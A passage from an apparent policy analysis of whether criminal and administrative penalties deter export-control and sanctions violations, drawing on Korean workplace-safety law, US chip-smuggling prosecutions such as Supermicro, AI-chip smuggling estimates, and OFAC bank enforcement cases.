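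The sample was also small and may have been unusually law-abiding. Three of the 48 manufacturers contacted agreed to take part, and one of those withdrew. About 12% of the people who received a letter from the mailing list logged in to the survey. When the researchers analysed the two groups separately, legal risk mattered among the manufacturers' managers and informal costs mattered in the mailing-list group. Because the legal scale combines arrest and lawsuits, it cannot separate the deterrent effects of criminal and civil law.

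### When governments make managers liable

Changes in the law offer evidence of how managers actually behave, and South Korea has run one of the most direct tests of criminal liability for them. Under its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), courts can punish business owners, responsible executives and companies that cause casualties by neglecting their safety duties. After a death, an executive who did not have the required safety measures in place faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about $750,000. The law took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with 50 or more employees. Smaller firms, which numbered 837,000 according to The Korea Times' *Ensuring workplace safety* (2024), were exempt for two more years, so researchers could compare them with workplaces the law covered.

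Workplace deaths were already falling before the law, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, reports a rate of 15.56 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 and 4.31 in 2021, the year before the law took effect. In its second year, larger workplaces had 12 fewer deaths than the year before, a fall of about 5%, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. But smaller workplaces, most of which were still exempt, had 34 fewer deaths, a fall of about 9%, according to the labour ministry. A building slump may explain part of both falls, since construction starts dropped by about 24% in 2023, as the business news site Bizhankook pointed out. So far, there is no sign in these figures that the threat of prison saved lives, though two years is a short time and the first sentences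 came only in April 2023.

Companies did react to the law. In an employers' federation survey of 367 firms with 50 or more employees, more than 70% had increased their safety budgets, according to Choi's *70% of Budgets Increased for Serious Accident Prevention Law*. Some of the effort went into protecting executives. Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* describes staff preparing paperwork to shield the chief executive from liability, and quotes critics who think firms care more about avoiding blame than about safety. An executive whose defence depends on showing that the required measures were in place has good reason to document them, whether or not they prevent accidents.

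The first two criminal sentences also suggest that earlier fines had not been enough to deter some firms. One chief executive received a suspended sentence, while the other went to prison for a year, partly because of three earlier fines for safety violations, according to Asia Economy.

An older natural experiment in banking, which involved no criminal law, produced clearer results. *For Richer, for Poorer*, by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws there protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Bankers who married later therefore had less household wealth at risk if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more money in the depression of the 1870s. A banker's wedding date probably had little to do with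 his honesty, so personal liability is a reasonable explanation for the difference.

Investors seem to expect something similar of modern directors. Kim, Chung and Wang (2026) found that Korean share prices rose when a legal change made it easier to hold board members liable for decisions that harm shareholders. The gain was larger at companies with low share prices relative to book value. These gains reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from what directors went on to do. The liability was also for harm to shareholders, who may gain when a company breaks an export rule.

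The United States has sent managers to prison more consistently for price-fixing than for any other business offence, but the record is hard to use as evidence of deterrence. Congress raised the maximum prison term from three years to ten in 2004. The same statute raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million and gave companies that confess some protection from private damages claims, so researchers cannot attribute later changes to the longer prison terms alone. Researchers also see only the cartels that authorities discover. If authorities discover fewer after a penalty goes up, fewer managers may be fixing prices, or those who do may be hiding it better.

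### Personal penalties without a criminal trial

The evidence from managers and bankers supports personal liability more than it supports criminal law. Agencies can also punish individuals, as BIS does with fines and denial orders. British financial regulators can fine or ban a senior bank manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they ran.

How much the threat of prison adds to deterrence depends on how often prosecutors charge individuals. *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to leniency for white-collar crime, reports that individual prosecutions accompany only 27% of leniency agreements with companies. Suppose a manager considers prison as bad as losing $5 million and an industry ban as bad as losing $1 million. If prosecutors convict one guilty manager in fifty and an agency bans one in five, the expected penalty is $100,000 from the prosecutors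 and $200,000 from the agency. Prosecutors would have to convict one in twenty-five to match the agency's expected penalty.

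## Have export control penalties changed how exporters behave?

Penalties have changed how some punished exporters behave, but nobody has shown that they have reduced illegal exports overall. The evidence so far comes from individual cases and from estimates of how many AI chips smugglers moved while the penalties were in force. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 for a bill that would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how well the semiconductor controls on China have worked.

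### Firms that thought the rule did not reach them

Some firms stop selling as soon as a rule changes, before any agency has punished anyone. In August 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to many foreign-made goods bound for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Of the three companies that made nearly all the world's hard drives, Western Digital and Toshiba stopped supplying Huawei, while Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives and sold Huawei about $1.1 billion worth over the next year. All three faced the same maximum penalty, so its size cannot explain why only Seagate carried on.

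In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million, which BIS estimated was more than twice the company's profit on its alleged illegal sales to Huawei. A fine of twice the profit deters only a firm that thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being punished.

Applied Materials also took a risk by relying on its own reading of the rules. Its customer was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2020. The goods were ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon to change its electrical properties. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the company partly built the machines in the United States, sent them to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing, and then shipped them to SMIC. BIS counted 56 re-exports or attempted re-exports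 between November 2020 and July 2022.

Applied Materials argued that the work in Korea was a "substantial transformation", a concept from customs law under which enough processing gives a product a new country of origin. BIS replied that the concept does not apply to export controls and called the arrangement evasion. After BIS listed SMIC, Applied Materials had kept selling it machines but sent them by a different route.

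The company disclosed that it had received grand jury subpoenas, so prosecutors did consider a criminal case. According to Arnold & Porter, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, both closed their investigations without taking action. Neither has said why, but a plausible reason is that wilfulness is hard to prove when a company has even a weak legal argument for its conduct.

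The administrative penalty was still severe. Nearly half of Applied Materials' revenue is gross profit, so a fine of twice the $126 million in sales was about four times its gross profit on the machines. BIS (2026) also announced that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company. Applied Materials is under a suspended denial order for three years and must complete two audits of its China business in that time. These terms affect the people who make such decisions, while a fine of less than 1% of annual revenue may not.

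### Guilty pleas

Cadence sold chip design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015, under the name of a different customer. One employee told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. With this evidence that the company had not simply misread the rules, prosecutors obtained a corporate guilty plea in July 2025, and BIS imposed its own $95 million penalty for the same sales. After each agency credited part of what the other collected, Cadence paid about $141 million, roughly three times the $45 million or so in sales and more than the administrative maximum would have allowed BIS to collect alone.

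Between 2010 and 2016 ZTE sent about $32 million of American equipment to Iran without licences. It paused after a news report exposed the trade in 2012, then resumed through another company while American investigators were looking into it. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended $300 million of that and a seven-year denial order.

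ZTE paid the $892 million due. It had told American officials that it was disciplining 35 employees involved in the scheme, partly by cutting their bonuses, but it paid the bonuses in full. BIS activated the denial order in April 2018 after finding out. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main business had stopped.

In June 2018 ZTE agreed to a new settlement under which it paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow to be forfeited after another breach, and replaced its board and senior management. It also had to pay for a compliance team chosen by BIS, and it faced a new, suspended ten-year denial order. BIS lifted the ban in July. Three months without American suppliers had led to changes in the company's leadership that the earlier fine, the largest in the history of export control, had not.

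The ban also showed why governments rarely impose denial orders on large companies. Within a month of the order, President Trump said publicly that too many Chinese jobs were at stake and that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business. Senators from both parties tried to restore the ban and failed. A large exporter could reasonably conclude that a denial order would hurt badly but might not last.

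### What firms pay for what they sold

Measured against the illegal sales, the penalties in these cases vary about a hundredfold.

| Case | Illegal sales | Amount paid | Paid per dollar of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE (2017 settlement only) | $32 million | $892 million | $28 |
| Cadence (2025) | $45 million | $141 million | $3.10 |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252.5 million | $2.00 |
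| Exyte (2026) | $2.9 million | $1.5 million | $0.53 |
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | $0.27 |

ZTE and Cadence, the two companies that pleaded guilty, paid the most per dollar of the sales at issue. That supports combining criminal and administrative penalties, though prosecutors chose the cases with the worst conduct. Among the administrative cases, the sales at issue were nearly nine times as large for Seagate as for Applied Materials, but Seagate's fine was only slightly bigger. These figures would be of little help to a compliance officer estimating the cost of a violation.

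Exyte is the only firm in the table that reported itself, and it still paid about 26% of its maximum. Considering only the fine, reporting was the better choice only if the chance of discovery was above that figure. Other considerations could favor either choice, since silence risks a criminal case or an export ban, while reporting brings legal fees and public embarrassment. Exyte's penalty gives firms that think discovery is unlikely little encouragement to report.

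### Supermicro in 2006 and 2026

Supermicro, a Californian server maker, has faced export enforcement twice, as Gerut (2026) describes in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*. Between 2001 and 2003 the company sold servers and other hardware to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. In 2006 it pleaded guilty and paid a $150,000 criminal fine, $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to OFAC. The total of $454,727 was about 0.15% of its sales that year. By then it had set up an export control programme, and the sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes".

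In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and sat on its board, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they called a "fixer". Prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and workers there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The Southeast Asian company was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, when it spent $99.7 million.

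Prosecutors say the group went to great trouble to get past inspections. Chang allegedly arranged for a friendly Supermicro auditor to do a check in 2024. Before a stricter audit in August 2025, he and Sun allegedly filled warehouses with hundreds of dummy servers, which Sun thought would take about 100 people. When a BIS officer came to inspect in December 2025, Sun allegedly staged the dummies again, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial numbers, and introduced himself under a false name.

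Some of Liaw's alleged messages show how he reacted to news of arrests. In March 2025 an executive at the Southeast Asian company sent him an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and said he was very concerned. Liaw reassured him and went on asking about orders. That August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests. He replied with a string of sobbing emojis, and prosecutors say he kept working with Chang and Sun. If the messages are genuine, Liaw knew that the government was arresting people for the same conduct and did not stop. The defendants responded to the risk mainly by hiding the trade better.

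Supermicro's shares fell 33% the day after prosecutors unsealed the charges, although the company itself has not been charged. One day's fall is weak evidence of how investors generally react, and studies of share prices after many export violations are a better guide. In June the company received a grand jury subpoena. In August its board reported that an internal investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). The company dismissed some sales and support staff. An internal review in 2024 had examined 11 export transactions and found no diversion, although prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then.

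Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 20 years in prison. His trial has been moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the accused in a separate Taiwanese case include two people from Supermicro and one from Nvidia.

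On 8 December American prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and used his own firms to hide who was buying (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Shao and Chang are both fugitives, so the threat of an American prison may have little effect on them as long as they stay out of the United States.

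### What the small fines did and did not do

An expert quoted by Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, says that big companies pay little attention to small penalties. That may well be true, but Supermicro's history is poor evidence for it, even though the simplest reading of that history is that small fines fail.

In 2006, BIS could fine firms at most $11,000 per violation in most cases. Supermicro settled 12 charges for $125,400, about 95% of the maximum. Congress raised the cap in 2007 and added the alternative of twice the transaction's value, so the 2006 fines are weak evidence of how firms respond to the present law.

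The two cases also involve different kinds of wrongdoing. In 2006 the company pleaded guilty, and the authorities named none of its founders. In 2026 prosecutors have accused individuals who allegedly deceived the company's auditors. A heavier corporate fine in 2006 would have cost Liaw money as a shareholder but would not have put him at personal risk.

Supermicro built a compliance programme around the time of the first case, and prosecutors say the defendants later had to work hard to fool it. But the programme was not strong. During the August 2025 audit, the compliance employee was allegedly away from the warehouse at entertainment paid for by the customer. The first case may have led to enough compliance to catch a careless salesperson, but not enough to stop a co-founder.

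Supermicro attracts attention because its name came up twice, while companies that BIS fined in 2006 and never had to fine again do not make headlines. A researcher would need to follow every company fined that year to learn whether small fines work.

### How much smuggling do prosecutors catch?

Becker's model depends on the chance of punishment, which is usually unknown. AI chips are an exception, because researchers have estimated the total amount smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put it at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. The middle estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

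Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate chip smuggling into China. The first totaled publicly alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of Chinese grey-market vendors by the amount each one sold. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Earlier estimates were lower, though the ranges overlap widely. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

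American prosecutions cover few schemes. In Epoch AI's list, the Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and three smaller cases (Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor) add about 3,500. The table divides the volume covered by prosecutions by Epoch AI's low, middle and high estimates of the total.

| What counts as prosecuted | If 290,000 smuggled | If 660,000 smuggled | If 1.6 million smuggled |
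|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the Supermicro servers, plus the smaller cases | 26% | 11% | 5% |
| All of the Supermicro servers, plus the smaller cases | 50% | 22% | 9% |
| The same, plus all the chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed | 88% | 39% | 16% |

The top row reflects uncertainty about how many Supermicro servers reached China. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth, although they say the Southeast Asian company sent on most of what it ordered. The bottom row is a generous estimate because it adds about 111,000 H100-equivalents that reporters could not trace. The December charges may cover only some of these or overlap with servers already counted.

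Between a twentieth and a half of the smuggled computing power has probably come up in an American prosecution, and about a fifth is a reasonable central guess. That guess is partly circular because Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to scale up the known cases. It chose a median of about 25%, drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The vendor method does not use that assumption, and dividing the Supermicro and smaller cases by its median of 700,000 also gives about 21%. This lends the guess some support, though the vendor method's range runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

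The share of smuggled chips covered by prosecutions also differs from the chance that a given smuggler is caught. Without the Supermicro case, prosecutions would cover about 0.5% of the middle estimate. Reporters counted roughly 70 to 100 sellers of restricted chips in China in 2024, many trading dozens of chips at a time. Selling the chips is legal there, which is one reason smugglers route them through third countries. Unlike a few suitcases of chips, a large scheme leaves behind warehouses, shipping records and nervous partners.

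These rates can go into the earlier calculation of when a fine deters. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys at that price keeps a third to a half of the resale value, before expenses. An immediate fine of twice the resale value would then deter if the chance of punishment exceeded 17% to 25%. If the fine came five years later, the chance would have to exceed 27% to 40%. A detection rate of about a fifth is near the low end of those thresholds, and this comparison assumes the smuggler can pay, which a shell company cannot. For chip smuggling, then, the risk of the maximum fine at best roughly offsets the profit, so most of the deterrence has to come from prison.

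The estimates give no sign that penalties were reducing chip smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the Justice Department was announcing arrests. But the United States also tightened its chip controls in 2025, which made smuggling more profitable, so smuggling might have grown even faster without the arrests. Epoch AI suggests that the recent break-up of several large operations may reduce smuggling, but its figures stop before the Supermicro indictment.

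### Enforcement budgets and higher fines

The enforcement arm of BIS had $87 million in funding in fiscal 2025. Peters told Congress that its cases brought in $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution that year, which he presented as a good return on public money. These sums are close to useless as a measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred everyone would collect nothing. The Cadence case alone may account for about half of the total, so the next year's figure could be very different even if exporters behave the same way.

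He is more persuasive when he says that smuggling is outgrowing the agency's resources and that violators take advantage of how few enforcement officers there are. The administration asked for a 123% increase in the 2026 enforcement budget, to about $194 million, and Congress has provided some additional money. If the extra officers doubled the chance of punishment from 20% to 40%, a fine paid after five years would deter most of the chip smugglers in the calculation above, provided they could pay it. An inspector who only counts boxes would add little to that chance, because dummy servers would pass the count.

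Peters also wants higher maximum fines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 on 22 April 2026 to approve a bill raising them (U.S. Congress bill record). Senator John Kennedy introduced a matching bill in June, and it is with the Senate Banking Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2026). Legislation to raise the fines was still pending in September (CSIS, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*).

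Raising the cap on fines would matter most for companies like Applied Materials, which paid the maximum and could have paid twice as much. It would have made no direct difference to Seagate, whose fine was about 14% of its maximum, and would make little difference to a smuggler's shell company. BIS could deter some firms more strongly today by seeking fines closer to the current maximum.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, also found that training and outreach have slowed, which could undo some of the benefit. Seagate and Applied Materials both got into trouble over what a rule meant, and clear advice before the sale would have cost less than a fine years later. However, a company may avoid seeking advice if it suspects it will be told not to make the sale.

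### A prosecution that punished the innocent

Anyone arguing for more criminal enforcement has to consider the case of Ohkawara Kakohki, a small Japanese company that makes spray dryers. These machines turn liquids into powder, and most go to makers of food, medicines and chemicals. Because they could also turn bacteria into a weapon, Japan requires an export licence for dryers that can be sterilised inside without being taken apart. In March 2020 the Tokyo police arrested the company's president, Masaaki Okawara, and two colleagues for exporting such dryers to China without a licence.

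The case depended on what "sterilise" meant. Police argued that running the heater while the machine was empty would kill bacteria inside it. The company answered that some parts never got hot enough, and its own tests supported this. Judges repeatedly refused the men bail. Okawara and one colleague spent about eleven months in custody. The third man, Shizuo Aishima, an adviser to the company, developed stomach cancer in detention and died in February 2021, still under indictment.

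Prosecutors dropped the case in July 2021, days before the trial was due to start. The company sued, and a serving police officer testified in the lawsuit that the investigation had been a fabrication. In May 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the arrests and the indictment had been unlawful and ordered the national and Tokyo governments to pay about ¥166 million (just over $1 million). Neither government appealed, and the police and prosecutors apologised.

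Proof beyond reasonable doubt is supposed to protect people from wrongful punishment, but it applies only at trial, and the worst punishment here, eleven months in a cell, came before one. An agency that made the same mistake about the dryers could have fined the company and later repaid the money, but nobody can give back the time in jail. Such errors weaken deterrence and also give honest engineers a reason to avoid controlled products altogether.

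Japanese detention practice made the harm much worse than it would have been in many other countries, so the case is a poor argument against ever prosecuting exporters, though a stronger one against prosecuting them over technical definitions that officials themselves have not settled. By contrast, if the evidence against the Supermicro defendants holds up, the hundreds of dummy servers show deliberate evasion rather than a disagreement about what a rule means.

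## Have sanctions penalties changed what banks and traders do?

Sanctions penalties have made banks and traders more cautious, and the evidence for this is stronger than any evidence that export control penalties change behavior. American trade with sanctioned countries fell after the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, punished violators, and some large banks stopped serving entire countries. Nobody has worked out how much of the lost business was illegal.

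### How OFAC enforces

OFAC publishes about a dozen cases a year and settles most of them. In 2025 it announced 14, including 11 settlements and three penalties it imposed without an agreement, according to Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. Other investigations end privately, often with a warning letter.

Strict liability lets OFAC fine a firm that did not intend to break the law, but a firm that hid what it was doing usually pays far more. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2025) describes an example of each from 2024. A Californian maker of musical instruments, whose staff knew that some goods were going to Iran but had no training in sanctions law, paid $41,591. A German company that used false documents to move a plastics plant from Australia to Iran paid about $14.6 million. The penalties differed partly because of the size of the deals,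 but also because OFAC judged the German case egregious.

The Justice Department can also prosecute wilful breaches. In 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its $969 million settlement with OFAC was the largest in the office's history. Binance's founder served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

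OFAC has so few penalty cases each year that a single large one can account for most of the annual total. Its penalties came to $42.7 million in 2022, $1.5 billion in 2023 and $48.8 million in 2024, while the number of cases stayed between 12 and 17.

### From many small fines to a few large ones

OFAC took 153 actions against companies in 2003, with an average fine of $22,858, and seven in 2018, with an average fine of $8.2 million, as the political scientist Bryan Early wrote in CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019). Early and his colleague Keith Preble call the first approach "fishing" and the second "whale-hunting". A 2007 law made whale-hunting possible by raising the maximum penalty to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Banks' exposure to fines grew the most, because a single customer relationship can involve thousands of illegal payments.

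The table uses Early and Preble's figures for three presidencies. The last column, calculated from the others, is an estimate of what American firms paid in a typical year.

| Period | Actions a year | Share against foreign firms | Average fine on American firms | Yearly fines on American firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 (Bush) | 90 | 4% | $31,658 | $2.7 million |
| 2009–2016 (Obama) | 20 | 20% | $2.3 million | $36 million |
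| 2017–2018 (Trump) | 12 | 43% | $0.9 million | $6 million |

If American firms broke the rules at a roughly constant rate, their expected penalty rose about thirteenfold under Obama, even though their chance of being fined fell by four-fifths. The expected penalty then fell by about five-sixths. Foreign firms faced much larger fines, averaging $139 million under Obama, so they paid more than nine-tenths of the total in those years.

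The drop in penalties after 2017 did not last. In 2019 OFAC collected about $1.3 billion, nearly all from two European banks, Standard Chartered and UniCredit. Early and Preble had linked the drop to the Trump administration's wish to reduce burdens on American business, and expected lower penalties to last.

Whale-hunting, or catching a few violators and punishing them heavily, follows Becker's advice. But Early and Preble think it works because memorable fines frighten managers into overestimating their own risk. This is hard to reconcile with research on corporate crime in general, which finds that inspections matter more than severe punishment. Each could be true of different firms. A bank has compliance staff who read every OFAC announcement, while a small exporter may never hear of a fine on a French bank. Preble and Early also showed that OFAC fines prominent companies more heavily.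 However, a comment published by the Washington International Trade Association points out that they inferred the effect on other companies from psychology and did not test it.

### Trade after a penalty

*Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson, 2022) tests how other firms react when OFAC punishes violators, using data on American trade with sanctioned countries from 2003 to 2015. Early and Peterson knew of no earlier empirical study of how particular enforcement policies affect the firms that sanctions are meant to restrain. They expected more frequent penalties and heavier penalties each to reduce trade further. They also expected American firms to react to penalties on foreign companies as well as on American ones, since both show that OFAC is watching.

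According to one study, OFAC's actions reduced American trade with sanctioned countries in many ways. The effect seems to reach beyond American firms. Over the same years, trade between third countries and the targets of American sanctions also fell after enforcement actions, even when the punished firm came from neither country.

This is the best evidence that penalties change the behaviour of firms that OFAC did not punish, but it cannot easily show whether the frequency or the severity of penalties matters more. For much of the period, OFAC was cutting the number of its cases while raising its fines. The United States was also tightening sanctions on Iran, which would have reduced trade even if OFAC had fined nobody.

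It is harder to tell whether the lost trade was lawful or illegal. Suppose American firms sell $100 million of goods a year to a sanctioned country, of which $80 million is lawful, such as food and medicine, and $20 million is illegal. After a large fine, sales drop to $85 million. The lost $15 million could be three-quarters of the illegal trade, nearly a fifth of the lawful trade, or a mix of the two.

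Lawful trade probably accounts for much of the fall, because trade statistics rely on what exporters declare. A smuggler who sends servers to Iran through Dubai declares a sale to Dubai, so the sale is missing from the figures for Iran both before and after a fine. The figures therefore can't show whether smuggling stopped or more firms turned to it. German banks also used an indirect route, lending to sanctioned countries through their foreign affiliates.

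A government trying to hurt another country's economy may benefit from the loss of lawful trade. Early and Peterson start from the finding that sanctions succeed more often when they cost the target more. The result deserves less weight from someone judging penalties by whether they stop violations, as with a rule that has a narrower purpose.

### BNP Paribas

In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to illegally moving more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Staff had removed sanctioned clients' names from payment messages so that banks in New York would not stop the payments. The bank paid about $8.9 billion, nearly all of it as forfeiture of the sums it had moved. New York's bank regulator also barred it from clearing dollars for parts of its business for a year. Thirteen employees lost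 their jobs, but prosecutors charged none of them.

BNP's penalty was about equal to the value of its illegal transactions, while Applied Materials paid twice the value of its own. But a bank keeps only a small fee on each payment. If BNP earned 1% on these transactions, it made about $88 million, and the penalty was about 100 times its gain. At that margin, OFAC's maximum fine of twice the transaction's value deters a bank when the chance of punishment exceeds 0.5%, compared with 20% for an exporter with a 40% margin. Fines based on transaction value therefore deter banks far more than manufacturers.

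BNP still carried on for years, though it knew that other banks had been in trouble. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO had paid $80 million in 2005 over similar transactions. BNP's managers may have thought they had almost no chance of being punished, or that American law did not bind them in Geneva and Paris, where the business was legal.

Large banks appear to have given up this kind of systematic evasion since then. The sanctions penalties that Société Générale paid in 2018 and UniCredit paid in 2019 were mostly for payments made before BNP's plea. The timing suggests that European banks changed course while American prosecutors were still investigating the industry, so the record penalty cannot have been the main cause. In 2010 Congress had also let the Treasury cut foreign banks off from the dollar system for dealing with certain Iranian banks, which was a greater threat than any fine.

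Standard Chartered is a less encouraging case. It paid $667 million in 2012 over its dealings with Iran and other sanctioned countries, and about $1.1 billion in 2019. Most of the violations in the 2019 case took place before the 2012 settlement, but some continued until 2014.

### Leaving whole countries

Banks also left countries where they could still do lawful business. When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU wanted European firms to keep trading with Iran and forbade them to comply with the restored American sanctions. European banks left anyway, so an American agency's fines evidently mattered more to them than their own governments' instructions. Portela (2021), in *Article Review 147*, adds that they refused payments for relief work, although sanctions normally exempt humanitarian aid.

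Banks' retreat went well beyond Iran. Banks pay each other across borders through correspondent accounts, which one bank holds for another. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements counted about a fifth fewer correspondent relationships in 2018 than in 2011, with the steepest losses in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Low profits explain some of the closures, since an account in a small country may never have earned much.

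*Broken Relationships*, a paper by the economists Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz, examines what happened in emerging Europe when local banks lost their correspondent accounts because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. The companies that used those banks, most of which nobody had accused of anything, exported less. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, and their revenue and employment fell.

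None of this research separates the effect of sanctions fines from the effect of money-laundering rules. A bank that closes an account in a risky country reduces its exposure to both, and rarely has reason to record which was the greater concern.

### What banks spend

American financial companies spent almost $46 billion in 2022 on complying with sanctions and overlapping rules, according to an estimate cited in *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience* (Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley, 2026). Dividing this by the 4,136 banks with federal deposit insurance gives an average of $11.1 million each, while OFAC's average fine on a financial company that year was $3.3 million. Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley infer that companies expect a violation to cost them more than the fine.

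Both averages are rough. The $46 billion covers financial companies in general, while the divisor counts only insured banks, so $11.1 million is probably too high. A few very large companies must also account for much of the spending. Nine of the ten fines were below $750,000 and the tenth was $24.3 million, so most were much smaller than the $3.3 million average.

The comparison also understates the puzzle, because very few firms are fined. If all ten fined companies had been among the 4,136 banks, the average bank's expected OFAC fine for 2022 would have been about $8,000. The average bank spent roughly 1,400 times that on compliance. Fines a hundred times larger would still not explain the spending.

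Anti-money-laundering rules explain much of this. Banks use the same staff and software to check customers for money laundering and sanctions risks, and the penalties for money-laundering failures are much heavier. In October 2026 the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, FinCEN, fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, while OFAC settled with it for $11.6 million, about 1% of that amount. According to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the official announcement, the bank admitted wilfully breaking anti-money-laundering law and failing to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* explains that a separate $750 million penalty from the bank's supervisor counted towards the $1.2 billion.

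Banks also fear prosecution, limits on their business and a loss of investors' confidence, though share prices seem to react only sometimes to OFAC's announcements. Supervisors expect a bank to have a compliance programme even if it has never broken a rule. Sanctions fines probably explain some of the $46 billion, but nobody has shown how much.

### What the money did not prevent

Bank of America's settlement with OFAC shows that expensive compliance systems can still fail. Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a blog post on the case, describes 475 apparent violations between September 2021 and April 2025, worth about $14.8 million. Most were payments through blocked banks, many of them Russian. The bank used a vendor's directory to choose the intermediary banks for its payments, and the directory still listed banks that OFAC had blocked. The screening software raised alerts, but analysts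 mistakenly dismissed some, and a rule meant to reduce repeat alerts dismissed others automatically.

The software also gave low or medium priority to customers whose name and date of birth exactly matched those of a blocked person. The bank took six months to fix this after discovering it.

A larger fine would not have deterred these mistakes, because nobody appears to have made them deliberately. It might have led the bank to hire more analysts or fix the faults sooner. The bank had known since March 2022 that its directory included blocked banks, but did not discover the full extent of the problem until OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025.

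Bank of America had also paid OFAC $16.6 million in 2014, partly for failing to identify blocked customers. Repeat penalties are common among financial firms. Berkowitz and colleagues found 12 financial firms that were penalized more than once between 2003 and 2023, including HSBC and American Express, with six penalties each. These 12 firms therefore received at least 32 of the roughly 80 penalties in the data. This does not prove that the fines failed, because a bank that handles millions of payments a day will make more errors than a small one, and a new penalty may concern conduct that predates the last one.

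### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) describes sanctions as an exception to the second Trump administration's general retreat from business regulation. OFAC announced no cases for almost five months after the inauguration, then 12 in the rest of 2025. One of them, against the San Francisco investment firm GVA Capital, accounted for about 81% of the year's $265 million in penalties. GVA had knowingly managed money for a sanctioned Russian billionaire, and OFAC imposed the maximum penalty of about $216 million, which may be more than a small investment firm can pay.

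OFAC was much more lenient with a company that reported itself. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the American broker Interactive Brokers, which settled more than 12,000 apparent violations in July 2025 for $11.8 million. The maximum penalty was $5.2 billion. The firm paid less than $1,000 per violation, while Bank of America, which had reported only 62 of its 475 apparent violations and answered some of OFAC's questions slowly, paid about $24,600. That gap is a much stronger reason to self-report than the halving of the base penalty, though other differences between the cases may explain part of it.

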